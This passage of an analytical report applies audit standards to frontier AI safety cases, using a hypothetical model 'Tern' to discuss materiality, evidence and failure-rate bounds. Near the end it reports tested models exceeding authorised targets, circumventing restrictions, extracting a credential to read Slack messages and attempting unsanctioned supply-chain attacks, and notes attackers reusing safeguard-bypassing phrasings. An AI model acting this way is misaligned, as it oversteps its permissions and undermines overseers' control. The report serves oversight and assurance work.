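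If only parts of a subject have suitable criteria, an auditor may still attest those parts, although the IAASB warns that the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. So if a developer asks for an opinion on overall risk, the auditor could instead offer opinions on the committee's approval and the test report. The developer might also reword the claim as "our board judged the risk acceptable under our procedure". An auditor could attest this fairly easily because it claims only that a required step took place, but the attestation would not tell readers whether the board was right.

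### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can establish that a developer followed its safety framework without establishing that the framework is adequate. Suppose Tern's successor scores 58% on the test, and the developer raises the threshold from 50% to 65% before releasing it. An auditor could correctly report that the developer complied with its framework for both models. Judging whether the new threshold is adequate means deciding whether a model that scores 64% is safe to give to a novice, which requires evidence about novices and weapons.

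Conversely, a developer can have an adequate framework and fail to comply with it. For example, staff might routinely take three days to review flagged accounts when the framework requires review within 24 hours.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes two kinds of review. In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are adequate to mitigate the risks.

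A compliance opinion has to name the version of the framework, because developers revise these documents often. Samadi lists four versions of Google DeepMind's framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

An auditor of compliance must still give some consideration to adequacy. If the intended user is a regulator deciding whether Tern may go on sale, a framework that leaves out an obvious route to harm is probably incomplete for that purpose. The same framework might be suitable for a board that only wants to know whether managers followed its rules. The IAASB allows for this difference by treating suitability as dependent on the circumstances. But none of the five characteristics directly requires criteria to be strict, and a lenient criterion can be reliable and easy to understand.

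Adequacy becomes easier to attest if someone other than the developer sets requirements for frameworks. For example, if a standard required developers to base every capability threshold on a trial with novices, an auditor could check whether Tern's developer had run one. Part of the adequacy question would then be a question of compliance, but somebody would still have to decide whether the standard was strict enough.

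Brundage and colleagues want auditors to address both questions by judging a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. Auditors could define the metrics and criteria themselves, which would stop developers from setting their own tests. But two auditors with different criteria may reach different verdicts, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to keep developers from choosing auditors this way, but common criteria would probably be needed as well.

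### Fair presentation and truth

An auditor can attest that a developer has presented its safety case fairly without attesting that the conclusion is true. Suppose five of the seven biologists on the panel endorsed Tern's 50% mark, and the other two thought that a model scoring 35% could already help a novice. If the developer reports the vote and the reasons on both sides, and discloses that nobody tested the mark on real novices, it has presented the panel's work fairly, though the two dissenters may still be right. Reporting only that "a panel of biologists endorsed the mark" would be unfair even if the five are right.

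The wording of the opinion determines what the auditor vouches for. The IAASB suggests "properly prepared" where the criteria describe a method of preparing the statement, and "fairly stated" where they include principles of fair presentation. If the auditor says the developer "properly prepared" Tern's safety case under its framework, the opinion covers how the developer put the case together. Calling the developer's claim that Tern gives novices no meaningful help "fairly stated" comes much closer to endorsing the claim, though few readers outside accountancy would notice the difference.

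An auditor whose opinion uses the word "fairly" must still consider whether a claim is true. A false claim is a misstatement if it is part of the statement and the criteria are good enough to test it. To limit the opinion to presentation, the auditor and the developer would have to agree on a narrower statement, such as that the safety case describes the developer's evidence and reasoning completely and accurately.

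Such an engagement would need rules on what a fair safety case contains. As a possible starting point, Samadi proposes that readers should be able to identify a claim's subject, scope, threat, threshold and supporting evidence, and the decision that follows from it. Samadi scores documents from 0 to 4 in eight categories and separately rates how much confidence the evidence deserves. A well-organised document can therefore score highly even if readers can't see the evidence behind it.

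The scores would be hard to use as audit criteria as they stand, because two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a document deserves a 2 or a 3. A 2 means the document is partly specified with important gaps, and a 3 means it is substantial, relevant to the decision and open about its limits.

### The safety case as a forecast

A safety case is partly a forecast of how much harm people will do with the model after release. *Demystifying the assurance of estimates and forward-looking information* (2026), by the accountancy bodies ACCA and CA ANZ, ranks historical information as the most certain, followed by estimates, which usually concern past or present conditions, and then forward-looking information. As uncertainty grows, auditors concentrate less on verifying outcomes and more on whether the assumptions, methods and disclosures are reasonable. In this ranking, the committee's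 approval of Tern is historical, Tern's capability is an estimate, and the risk of releasing it is forward-looking.

Accountants examine forecasts of profits and cash flow under the IAASB's standard ISAE 3400. The standard covers only financial information, so an auditor could not apply it directly to Tern. But it shows how the profession gives an opinion on events that have not happened.

The auditor must first know which assumptions are best estimates, meaning that management expects them to hold, and which are hypothetical. A company might, for example, estimate its profits on the hypothetical assumption that it builds a new factory. The IAASB calls the result a forecast if all the assumptions are best estimates and a projection if any are hypothetical. The auditor gathers evidence on whether the best estimates are reasonable. Hypothetical assumptions don't need such evidence, but they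 must fit the purpose of the document and not be clearly unrealistic. The auditor also checks that management calculated the figures correctly from the assumptions, disclosed the important ones and used accounting principles consistent with its past accounts.

The auditor ordinarily gives only negative assurance on a forecast's assumptions, which the IAASB describes as a moderate level of assurance. The IAASB reasons that evidence about the future is speculative, but it permits a positive opinion on the assumptions when the auditor has enough support. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, lists only limited assurance for assumptions. The auditor can give a positive opinion that management prepared the forecast properly from those assumptions, but gives no opinion on whether the forecast will come true.

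An opinion on Tern along these lines might read:

> We examined the evidence for the developer's assumptions about Tern's users, safeguards and operating context. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that these assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the safety case. In our opinion, the developer has properly prepared the safety case from them. We express no opinion on whether Tern will cause harm.

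Much of this approach carries over to safety cases. Under ISAE 3400, an auditor must turn down a forecast with clearly unrealistic assumptions, and could likewise turn down a safety case that assumed nobody would try to get round the safeguards. A forecast may not extend beyond the period for which management has a reasonable basis for its assumptions, and the IAASB accepts that this period could be short for a new product. The auditor also concentrates on the assumptions that affect the result most. For Tern, these would include the blocking rate. If people make 10,000 dangerous requests a year, 80 get through at a blocking rate of 99.2%, and 160 at 98.4%.

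The rule on hypothetical assumptions would be harder to adopt. Tern's safety case applies only while the model's weights stay private. If the developer labelled this a hypothetical assumption, the auditor would not need evidence that the developer's data centres were secure. The reader would then get a projection of what happens if nobody steals the model, which is a poor basis for a release decision. An auditor of safety cases should probably insist on best estimates for anything the top claim depends on.

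Safety cases also depend on arguments that financial forecasts mostly don't need. An accountant can recalculate next year's profit from the expected sales and costs, but a developer can only argue from a test score of 38% that a novice will fail to make a weapon. That argument may be bad even if each assumption is reasonable, so the auditor would have to judge it, as well as check the arithmetic, to say that a safety case is "properly prepared".

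The analogy with financial forecasts is weakest on track records. Under ISAE 3400, auditors should consider how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were, and a profit forecast can be checked within a year or so. Catastrophes are too rare to provide a similar record. If a model had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing one each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without any. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence that the yearly risk was one in ten million rather than one in a hundred. Developers could build up a record on predictions about more common events, such as how many people will get past the safeguards in the first month.

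Investors can use an audit opinion that doesn't cover whether a forecast will come true, because they can give less weight to a forecast they doubt or buy fewer shares. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to judge how much harm is likely, and would have to do so without the auditor.

### Compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper from GovAI, is a developed proposal for checking the narrower claims. It compares several options for who could review a company's compliance with its framework, what information they could use, how they could assess compliance, what they could disclose, how the findings could affect development and release, and when reviews could take place. For each of these questions, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could start with a modest review and extend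 it later.

A review could be either an attestation or a direct engagement. Reviews are expected to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, and could make people inside and outside the companies more confident that they do. The paper acknowledges that reviews could create security risks, add costs and damage a company's reputation, and suggests that practices from other industries could partly reduce these problems.

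A compliance review would suit the claims about the committee's approval and the test report. It could also cover the claims about Tern's capability and safeguards if the framework set precise tests for them. It would not show that the overall risk is acceptable, because that depends on whether the framework is adequate.

By May 2025, two companies, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. That December, in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) still found little evidence that assurance extended to compliance with safety frameworks.

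Gomez and colleagues also compare audits of a model's behaviour with audits of a developer's governance, such as who may approve a release. They judge that governance audits cost less, disrupt releases less and go out of date more slowly. They discuss internal audit, in which a company's own audit function reports to its board, but most of the comparison should apply to external auditors too. Auditing the model, however, examines the source of the danger directly. So the claims that auditors can attest most cheaply and consistently tend to bear only indirectly on whether the model is dangerous.

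### Accurate findings that mislead about the company

Brundage and colleagues warn of abstraction errors because they think risk arises from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices interact, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Isolated evaluations of models and systems therefore cannot by themselves establish all of a company's safety and security claims.

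Several accurate findings about Tern could mislead in this way. An auditor might confirm that Tern blocks 99.2% of the test requests, while users learn to split a dangerous request into twenty harmless-looking ones. The safeguards might be excellent, but as Gomez and colleagues note, controls on a model's behaviour do not protect its weights from theft. The safety committee might have approved Tern as the framework requires, even though the chief executive can overrule the committee and did so for two other models.

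A compliance review is less prone to these errors than a test of a single model, because a safety framework usually applies to all of a developer's frontier models. The review is still limited to what the framework covers. If the framework doesn't address employees' use of unreleased models, the developer can comply fully and the reviewer may have no reason to examine that use.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to take an organisation-wide view. They accept that individual audits may concentrate on particular areas, provided that audits as a whole cover all three sources of risk. But a claim such as "the developer manages its risks well" is too vague to attest. The auditor would have to break it into narrower claims with suitable criteria, then consider whether the list left out anything important. No framework can guarantee that nothing important is missing, because its writers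 may not have thought of every risk.

ISAE 3000 has a modest safeguard against selective reporting. When a company asks for an opinion on only part of a subject, the IAASB suggests that the auditor may consider whether that part meets the users' needs, and whether the company has left out more significant parts with worse results. Before attesting Tern's blocking rate, an auditor could therefore ask whether the developer has a riskier model on which it has not sought an opinion. The IAASB does not require this, so auditors have some freedom over how far to look beyond the model they are examining.

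## When an error in a safety case is material

A long safety case will probably contain some mistakes, and even an auditor with suitable criteria has to decide which of them matter. The specimen conclusions on Tern were that the developer's claim was fairly stated "in all material respects". An auditor who finds several errors can still sign such a conclusion if they judge that none is material.

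### How auditors judge materiality

Under ISAE 3000, an error or omission is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions that intended users make based on the statement. Auditors must consider materiality when they plan their work and when they evaluate the errors they have found. Because materiality depends on what users need, the IAASB sets it at the same level for limited and reasonable assurance, even though an auditor giving limited assurance is more likely to miss an error.

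The auditor may assume that users know the subject reasonably well, read the statement with care, understand that some measurements are uncertain, and make reasonable decisions. The auditor ordinarily considers the needs that users share as a group, unless the engagement is designed for particular users.

Auditors consider an error's nature as well as its size relative to the reported figure. A small error may be material if it hides a breach of the law, if it was deliberate, or if it moves a result across a threshold. In one of the IAASB's examples, a company has complied with nine provisions of a law and broken one. The auditor has to consider how important the broken provision is and how it relates to the rest. If Tern's developer carried out nine of the ten steps in its framework but skipped the biological weapons test, the nine completed steps would do little to make up for the omission.

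Errors that are small individually can be material together. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) describes a company that reports the waste from four production sites. The auditor has set materiality at 5,000 units, and the figures for three sites are wrong by 2,550, 1,977 and 1,052 units. No single error reaches 5,000, but they total 5,579, so the report is materially misstated.

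To guard against this, auditors plan their tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality. In the guide's examples, it is 65% of materiality for a company with many locations and a history of errors, and 85% for one with few locations and no such history. Auditors must also tally the errors the company has not corrected, except those that are clearly trivial.

The same thing can happen within a single claim about Tern. The developer reports 1,984 blocked requests out of 2,000 and needs at least 1,980. Suppose staff wrongly scored three answers as blocked, and Tern blocked two others only because staff ran them on an older version. Correcting either mistake alone leaves at least 1,981, but correcting both leaves 1,979, so the claim is false.

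### Percentage rules in financial audits

Some companies and auditors have used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% is immaterial unless it involves something egregious, such as senior managers misappropriating money. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, warned against relying on this rule.

The bulletin describes a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff accepted a percentage as a first step, but wrote that relying on one alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". An error below 5% can still turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations, put the company in breach of a loan agreement, or earn its managers a bonus. The staff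 took their test from the US Supreme Court, which asks whether a reasonable investor would probably have viewed the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information.

The staff also said that a material overstatement of revenue is still material if the company overstates its expenses by the same amount. They added that a company should not assume a small deliberate error is immaterial, since managers who adjust a figure on purpose presumably think investors will care about it.

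The bulletin is a staff interpretation, not a Commission rule, but it has lasted. On the bulletin's 25th anniversary, Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reported that experts thought it had fared well, including its architect, former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner.

### What is different about a safety case

An accountant judging whether an error is material can start with a percentage of profit, because most errors in accounts can be measured in the same currency and most investors want to know how much the company earns. A safety case has no equivalent of profit, and its users want to know different things.

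*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) defines a safety claim partly by its potential to inform decisions about governance, standards or procurement. People making these decisions could tolerate different errors. Suppose Tern's developer had reported a blocking rate of 99.8% when the true rate was 99.1%. A regulator that only wanted a rate of at least 99% would make the same decision either way. But 90 of every 10,000 dangerous requests would get through, instead of the 20 implied by the reported rate, and an insurer who knew this might charge much more to cover the developer.

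According to the IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021), if the criteria require a company to consider groups with different needs, the auditor may need to use the threshold of the least tolerant group. In its example, regulators would investigate an industrial site only after ten health and safety incidents, but people in the surrounding community would change their decisions after two, so the auditor sets materiality at two.

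This helps only those who count as intended users. People who would die in an attack may never have read the safety case or based a decision on it, so an error could endanger them without being material to them in the accounting sense. A regulator can stand in for them if it is an intended user. The criteria could also require "double materiality", which covers a company's effects on the outside world as well as the financial effects on the company.

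Errors in different parts of a safety case are also hard to add up. The IAASB notes that an auditor may have no reasonable basis for adding errors about hazardous waste to errors about harmless waste. Similarly, an auditor of Tern could not add a six-point error on the laboratory test to a two-hour delay in reviewing flagged accounts.

Errors in a safety case can compound. Suppose a developer reports that 1% of dangerous requests get past its safeguards and that staff fail to stop the people behind 10% of those. If the two rates are independent, 10 out of every 10,000 dangerous requests succeed. If one of the true rates is twice the reported figure, 20 succeed, and if both are, 40 succeed.

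The most serious errors may be impossible to quantify. If the developer ran every test on an older version of Tern than the one it is releasing, every figure in the safety case could be accurate, but none would describe the released model. The IAASB calls the effects of an error pervasive if, for example, they are not confined to one part of the statement. A material error with pervasive effects requires an adverse conclusion.

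### Three ways to set materiality

Without a standard for safety cases, an auditor could judge whether an error is material in at least three ways. They could consider how close a result is to a threshold, whether the argument still holds once the error is corrected, or how much the error changes the expected harm.

The distance to a threshold is the easiest to calculate. Tern answered 76 of the 200 laboratory questions correctly and has to stay below 100, so the capability claim fails if staff wrongly marked 24 correct answers as incorrect. The safeguard claim fails if five of the 2,000 scores are wrong. An auditor therefore knows before starting that the safeguard transcripts need to be checked much more closely.

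Existing guidance supports this method. The IAASB describes a chief executive who earns a bonus if customer satisfaction reaches 75%. The company reports 77%, but the true figure is 74%, so the error is probably material. If the target had been 90%, the same error might be immaterial because the company would not have claimed to meet it.

This method works only if the threshold is in the right place. If Tern's developer raised its threshold from 50% to 65%, the auditor could tolerate 53 wrongly marked answers instead of 23, although Tern would be no safer. The method also treats a model that scores just below the threshold like one that scores far below it, and it can't be applied to claims without a number.

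To judge whether an error is material, the auditor replaces the false statement with the true one and checks whether the safety case's conclusion still follows. This works for any kind of error, including a test run on the wrong version of the model. It suits safety cases because the developer has already set out which claims depend on which evidence.

But this test is too forgiving if the auditor applies it only to the top claim. If Tern lacks dangerous abilities, the top claim still holds even if the safeguards don't work at all, and a regulator would surely want to know that they had failed. A developer could also protect itself from findings of material error by adding spare arguments. The auditor should therefore apply the test to each claim and treat the loss of a whole line of argument, such as the one about safeguards, as material.

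Under the third method, an error is material if correcting it raises the expected harm (the probability of harm multiplied by its size) by more than a set amount. This would measure different errors in a common unit, which an insurer might find useful. It would also show that a change far below a capability threshold can matter.

However, the auditor would need probabilities that nobody can estimate well. At the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a probability of one in ten million a year, an event that kills 1,000 people adds 0.0001 expected deaths a year. If the true probability were a thousand times higher, it would add 0.1. An auditor who tolerated an error of one expected death a year would therefore treat a thousandfold breach of the limit as immaterial. Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the reported risk would fix this, but the risk would still be hard to estimate.

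A sensible auditor would probably use all three methods. The distance to a threshold gives a number for planning the tests, and the argument test is better for judging the errors found. Rough estimates of harm can help decide which claims should be allowed the least error. The auditor still has to ask what the users would do differently if they knew of an error.

### An invented example: the faulty grader

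In a hypothetical example, another developer tests its model on 100 hazardous tasks. Its framework requires stronger safeguards before release if the model succeeds at 20% or more of them. The auditor discovers that the program grading the attempts has marked 10 successes as failures.

| | Reported score of 12% | Reported score of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 22% | 13% |
| Size of the error | 10 points | 10 points |
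| Share of true successes the grader missed | 45% | 77% |
| Does the true score reach the 20% mark? | Yes | No |

If the developer reported 12%, the error is material by almost any standard. The true score is above the mark, so the framework requires stronger safeguards, and a regulator that relied on the report might have allowed a release it would otherwise have stopped.

If the developer reported 3%, an error of 10 points still leaves the model below the threshold. Under a percentage rule, this would be the worse error, because the grader missed a larger share of the successes. The distance method would class it as immaterial, because it is smaller than the 17-point gap between the reported score and the threshold.

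Under the argument test, the error can still be material even though the model has not crossed the threshold today. Suppose the safety case allows for the score to rise by 10 points after release as users find better ways to prompt the model. The reported score of 3% would rise to 13% and stay below the threshold, but the true score of 13% would rise to 23% and cross it, which makes the error material. If the safety case makes no such allowance, the auditor could reasonably decide that the error is immaterial.

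The developer should report the second error in either case. If the next model scored 15%, a regulator watching how quickly models improve would mistake a two-point increase for a much larger one. The same grader may also have marked other tests. An auditor who found the ten mistakes by rereading half of the 97 recorded failures should expect about ten more in the other half, which would bring the true score to about 23%. The IAASB similarly warns that an auditor may need to do more work if the criteria permit an error rate of 10% and a test finds 9%.

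Correcting the score takes almost no effort, so a refusal would be a reason for suspicion. Under the IAASB's guidance, an error is more likely to be material if the company is reluctant to correct it for reasons other than believing it is immaterial. If the developer refuses and the auditor still considers the error immaterial, they can give a clean conclusion and describe the faulty grader as a separate finding in a longer report.

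Brundage and colleagues note that frontier audits allow companies to fix problems before anyone publishes the results. That is mostly good, but if the developer corrects the score, readers who see only the new figure of 13% may never learn that the developer's own checks had failed. The developer should disclose the fault along with the corrected score, particularly if it used the same grader for earlier models.

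### Unlikely events and the Illinois definition

An auditor should not dismiss an error in the estimated probability of a catastrophe just because both the reported and the corrected figures are tiny. The IAASB accepts that an error in a figure near zero, such as the amount of water a company discharges, can be immaterial even if it is large in percentage terms, though it says that even one death at a mine in a year would probably be material. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is also close to zero, but a catastrophe would be much worse than a mine accident.

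Standard-setters also disagree somewhat about uncertain figures. The SEC bulletin quotes the US accounting standard-setter, the FASB, as saying that a larger error may be immaterial when a figure is harder to estimate precisely. The IAASB holds that inherent uncertainty does not affect materiality, provided the company discloses it and is as precise as the criteria require. The IAASB's approach is safer for catastrophic risks, because under the FASB's an auditor could allow the most room for error in the claims that the developer understands least.

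Legislators have set numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm, which an auditor might consider using to judge materiality. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

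This definition determines which harms a developer must deal with. It doesn't set how wrong the developer's statement about them may be, and its drafters could not have wanted auditors to use 50 deaths as that tolerance. If an auditor ignored any error that added fewer than 50 expected deaths, the developer could hide a 4% yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths, because the expected number is only 40.

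In the definition, "material" describes a risk, whereas auditors apply the word to an error in a statement. A developer could describe a material risk accurately, and its statement would then contain no misstatement. It could also misreport a test score badly enough to change a regulator's decision, even if nobody could show that the error made 50 deaths more likely.

The bill separately prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The bill's list of definitions doesn't include "materially", so auditors won't find a threshold for material error there.

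The 50-person figure can still help an auditor in one situation, when an error moves a risk out of the law's scope. If a developer estimates that an incident would injure 40 people and leaves it out of its assessment, but the corrected estimate is 60, the error is probably material even though the difference is only 20 people.

### Whether the auditor is choosing an acceptable risk

One objection is that setting materiality for a safety case requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. An auditor who treats the change from 3% to 13% as immaterial has in effect decided that a regulator should not mind the model succeeding at ten additional hazardous tasks. Auditors have no more authority to decide this than to set the risk limit itself.

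Accountants would answer that they are predicting what users care about, not applying their own views. This is fairly convincing for company accounts, because auditors have long experience of how investors and lenders use an earnings figure. It is less convincing for frontier AI, where regulators have made few release decisions to learn from. An auditor guessing what a reasonable regulator would want will find it hard to keep their own views about risk out of the guess.

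The auditor can disclose what they chose to treat as material. The IAASB permits, but does not require, a longer report that includes materiality levels. For Tern, the auditor could state that they treated five wrongly scored transcripts as material to the safeguard claim, and any test of the wrong version as material to the whole safety case. A regulator who thought this too lenient could then ask for more work. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue for stating assurance levels explicitly, because this helps people see which assumptions remain untested.

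Disclosing the tolerances doesn't remove the need for judgement, however, and it helps only readers who can act on them. A developer that learned the tolerances before the audit could also misstate test scores by just less than the permitted amount. The SEC staff had the same worry about managers who misstate earnings by just less than a percentage threshold. The auditor should keep detailed tolerances confidential during the work and publish them with the conclusion.

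For the most dangerous capabilities, it would be better for a public authority to set the tolerances as part of the criteria. The IAASB already allows criteria to discuss materiality, which gives auditors a frame of reference. A regulator could, for example, require auditors to treat an error as material if it moves a capability score by five points or removes a line of argument. Auditors would still have to judge errors the rule did not anticipate, but the decision about acceptable risk would rest mainly with someone who has the authority to make it.

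## What evidence reasonable assurance would take

An auditor who knows which errors would be material still needs enough evidence to find them. The auditor can check some claims in a safety case against records, much as they would check a company's accounts. Claims about how a model behaves depend mostly on tests, and the model may behave differently in use.

### How an auditor would gather evidence

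The IAASB lists seven procedures for gathering evidence. The same seven appear in *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US public companies.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | Example for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines records or physical assets | Reads the safety committee's minutes and the original test logs |
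| Observation | Watches staff carry out a process | Watches staff review flagged accounts |
| Inquiry | Asks knowledgeable people | Interviews the engineers who ran the laboratory test |
| Confirmation | Gets a written answer directly from an outside party | Asks the outside red-teamers to send their report to the auditor |
| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Works out the blocking rate from the logs |
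| Reperformance | Independently repeats work that staff did | Reruns some of the 200 questions |
| Analytical procedures | Checks whether figures fit together | Compares Tern's 38% with the scores of earlier models |

An auditor of a safety case would probably also want to run new tests that the developer never ran.

In general, the IAASB considers evidence more reliable if it comes from outside the company, if the auditor obtained it directly, or if someone wrote it down at the time. So the auditor's own rerun of a test counts for more than the developer's log, and the log counts for more than an engineer's memory of the result. There are exceptions, such as evidence from an outside source who doesn't know the subject. Different kinds of evidence that agree also count for more together than separately. But the PCAOB warns that more of the same evidence cannot make up for poor quality, so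 if a faulty program graded Tern's 2,000 test requests, using it to grade another 20,000 wouldn't help.

Records are good evidence that something happened, such as the committee's approval of Tern, but weaker evidence that nothing else happened. To check that the developer left out no test runs, the auditor would need a list of runs from a source other than the team that wrote the safety case, such as the job log of the developer's computing cluster. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information from the company, or to test the company's own checks on them.

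An auditor can rerun part of a test to check whether the developer's result is reproducible, provided they choose the items at random. They may also select items that look suspicious, but under the PCAOB's rules they can't project those results to the rest of the test. Nor can they project results from red-teaming that targets weak spots. If specialists get past Tern's safeguards in 10 of 100 such attempts, the auditor learns that the safeguards can fail, but can't conclude that they fail for 10% of dangerous requests.

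New tests can expose a problem with an old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have come across those flaws before, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the first version and 5.5% on the second. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so familiarity with the older ones needn't explain the whole difference.

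Familiarity with a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. Familiarity with a test of safeguards is riskier because it makes the model look safer than it is. If Tern's developer had trained it to refuse the same 2,000 requests, Tern might refuse nearly all of them and still answer others that the developer hadn't thought of.

Interviews help an auditor decide where to look. An engineer might mention that colleagues had to score the ambiguous answers in a hurry. The PCAOB doesn't accept the word of company staff as sufficient evidence by itself, so the auditor would have to rescore those answers.

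### Experts and representations

Few auditors know enough biology to judge Tern's threshold claim, so most would need experts. The auditor must evaluate an expert's competence and objectivity, learn enough about the field to follow the work, and judge whether the work is adequate. The auditor also remains fully responsible for the conclusion. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor who mentions an expert in the report can't imply that the expert's involvement reduces that responsibility.

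The biologists who endorsed Tern's 50% mark worked for the developer, so their endorsement calls for more caution. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether a company could influence its specialists' judgements, and to evaluate the data, assumptions and methods the specialists used. For Tern, the auditor might ask who chose the seven biologists, what the developer paid them, and whether they saw every test result. Even if the answers are satisfactory, the endorsement is still a majority opinion that nobody has tested on novices.

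Expert estimates are especially hard to use if the developer hasn't set a cutoff in advance. Anthropic had expert teams work with its model Claude Mythos 5.2 as part of its assessment of biological threats. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the next threshold. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but asked what higher number would have reached it. An auditor could check how the graders arrived at 15 days, but without a cutoff they couldn't confirm that 15 was low enough.

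The auditor must also obtain written representations from the developer, for instance that it ran no other tests of Tern's biological abilities. A refusal to sign one is also evidence. The IAASB treats these representations as necessary but insufficient on their own, and even a reliable one doesn't reduce the other evidence the auditor needs.

### What a test with no failures proves

Much of the evidence in a safety case is that something did not happen, such as a safeguard failing or the model misbehaving. How much this proves depends on the number of trials.

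Suppose the safeguards fail on a fraction *p* of dangerous requests. The chance that they get through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n**

If an auditor runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be zero, but the auditor can't tell that from the trials. If it is 0.1%, a million attempts to cause a failure would succeed about 1,000 times.

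In Tern's monitoring trial, staff reviewed all 60 planted accounts in time. The upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 5%, so the trial can't rule out that staff miss nearly one account in twenty.

Tern's safeguards let 16 of the 2,000 test requests through, so the 99.2% blocking rate is correct for that sample. But if the developer claims that Tern blocks at least 99% of all requests of that kind, the sample is too small to support a confident opinion. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2%, and safeguards that let through exactly 1% would do at least this well about 22% of the time. At the same blocking rate, the developer would need about 7,000 requests to bring the bound below 1%.

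A result of zero is hard to interpret without the number of trials. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when its task was difficult or impossible, while Astra never did. In a second test, which measured whether models try to circumvent restrictions, Sol's rate was 0.29% and Astra's was 0.00%. OpenAI's table of these results has percentages but no trial counts. If Sol's 0.29% came from a single failure, there were about 340 trials. Zero failures in that many trials would still be consistent with a failure rate for Astra as high as nearly 0.9%, three times Sol's measured rate. With 10,000 trials each, that upper limit would fall to 0.03%, and Astra would clearly be the better model on this test.

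The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched sets a yearly limit of one in ten million on the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody could confirm that limit through trials, because each trial would have to be a full year of use, and the developer would need about 30 million of them without a catastrophe.

### Why attackers and agents break the assumptions

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

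Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose a developer writes 30 dangerous requests and has a program reword each one 100 times, for 3,000 trials. If the model treats every version of a request alike, the developer has effectively run only 30 trials. With no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past Tern's safeguards. A random test of 3,000 phrasings has about a 74% chance of missing every one that works, and the auditor would then report that the safeguards fail at most 0.1% of the time. But an attacker who finds a working phrasing can reuse it on any copy of Tern and share it with others, so nearly all their attempts may soon succeed.

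Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking many actions on a computer, cause a different problem because small risks per action add up over a task. If an agent does something harmful in 0.1% of its actions, and the actions are independent, it will do so at least once in about 63% of tasks that take 1,000 actions. An auditor who had tested 3,000 single actions without a failure couldn't rule out that rate. In practice the actions aren't independent, because one early mistake can change everything the agent does afterwards. Testing whole tasks avoids some of these problems, but long tasks are expensive to run, so auditors can run fewer trials.

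OpenAI has at least tried to make the trials resemble real use. Its Astra system card describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra's rate works out at about one flag per 1,600 tasks. In one flagged case, the model extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages.

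The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra in different simulations that September and found that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Both results can be right because the tasks differed. Socket, a security company, points out that OpenAI's findings support the conclusion that Astra behaved better in the settings tested, but not that it will stay within its limits everywhere.

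### Results that change with the test conditions

The same model can score very differently on the same problems depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results on unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

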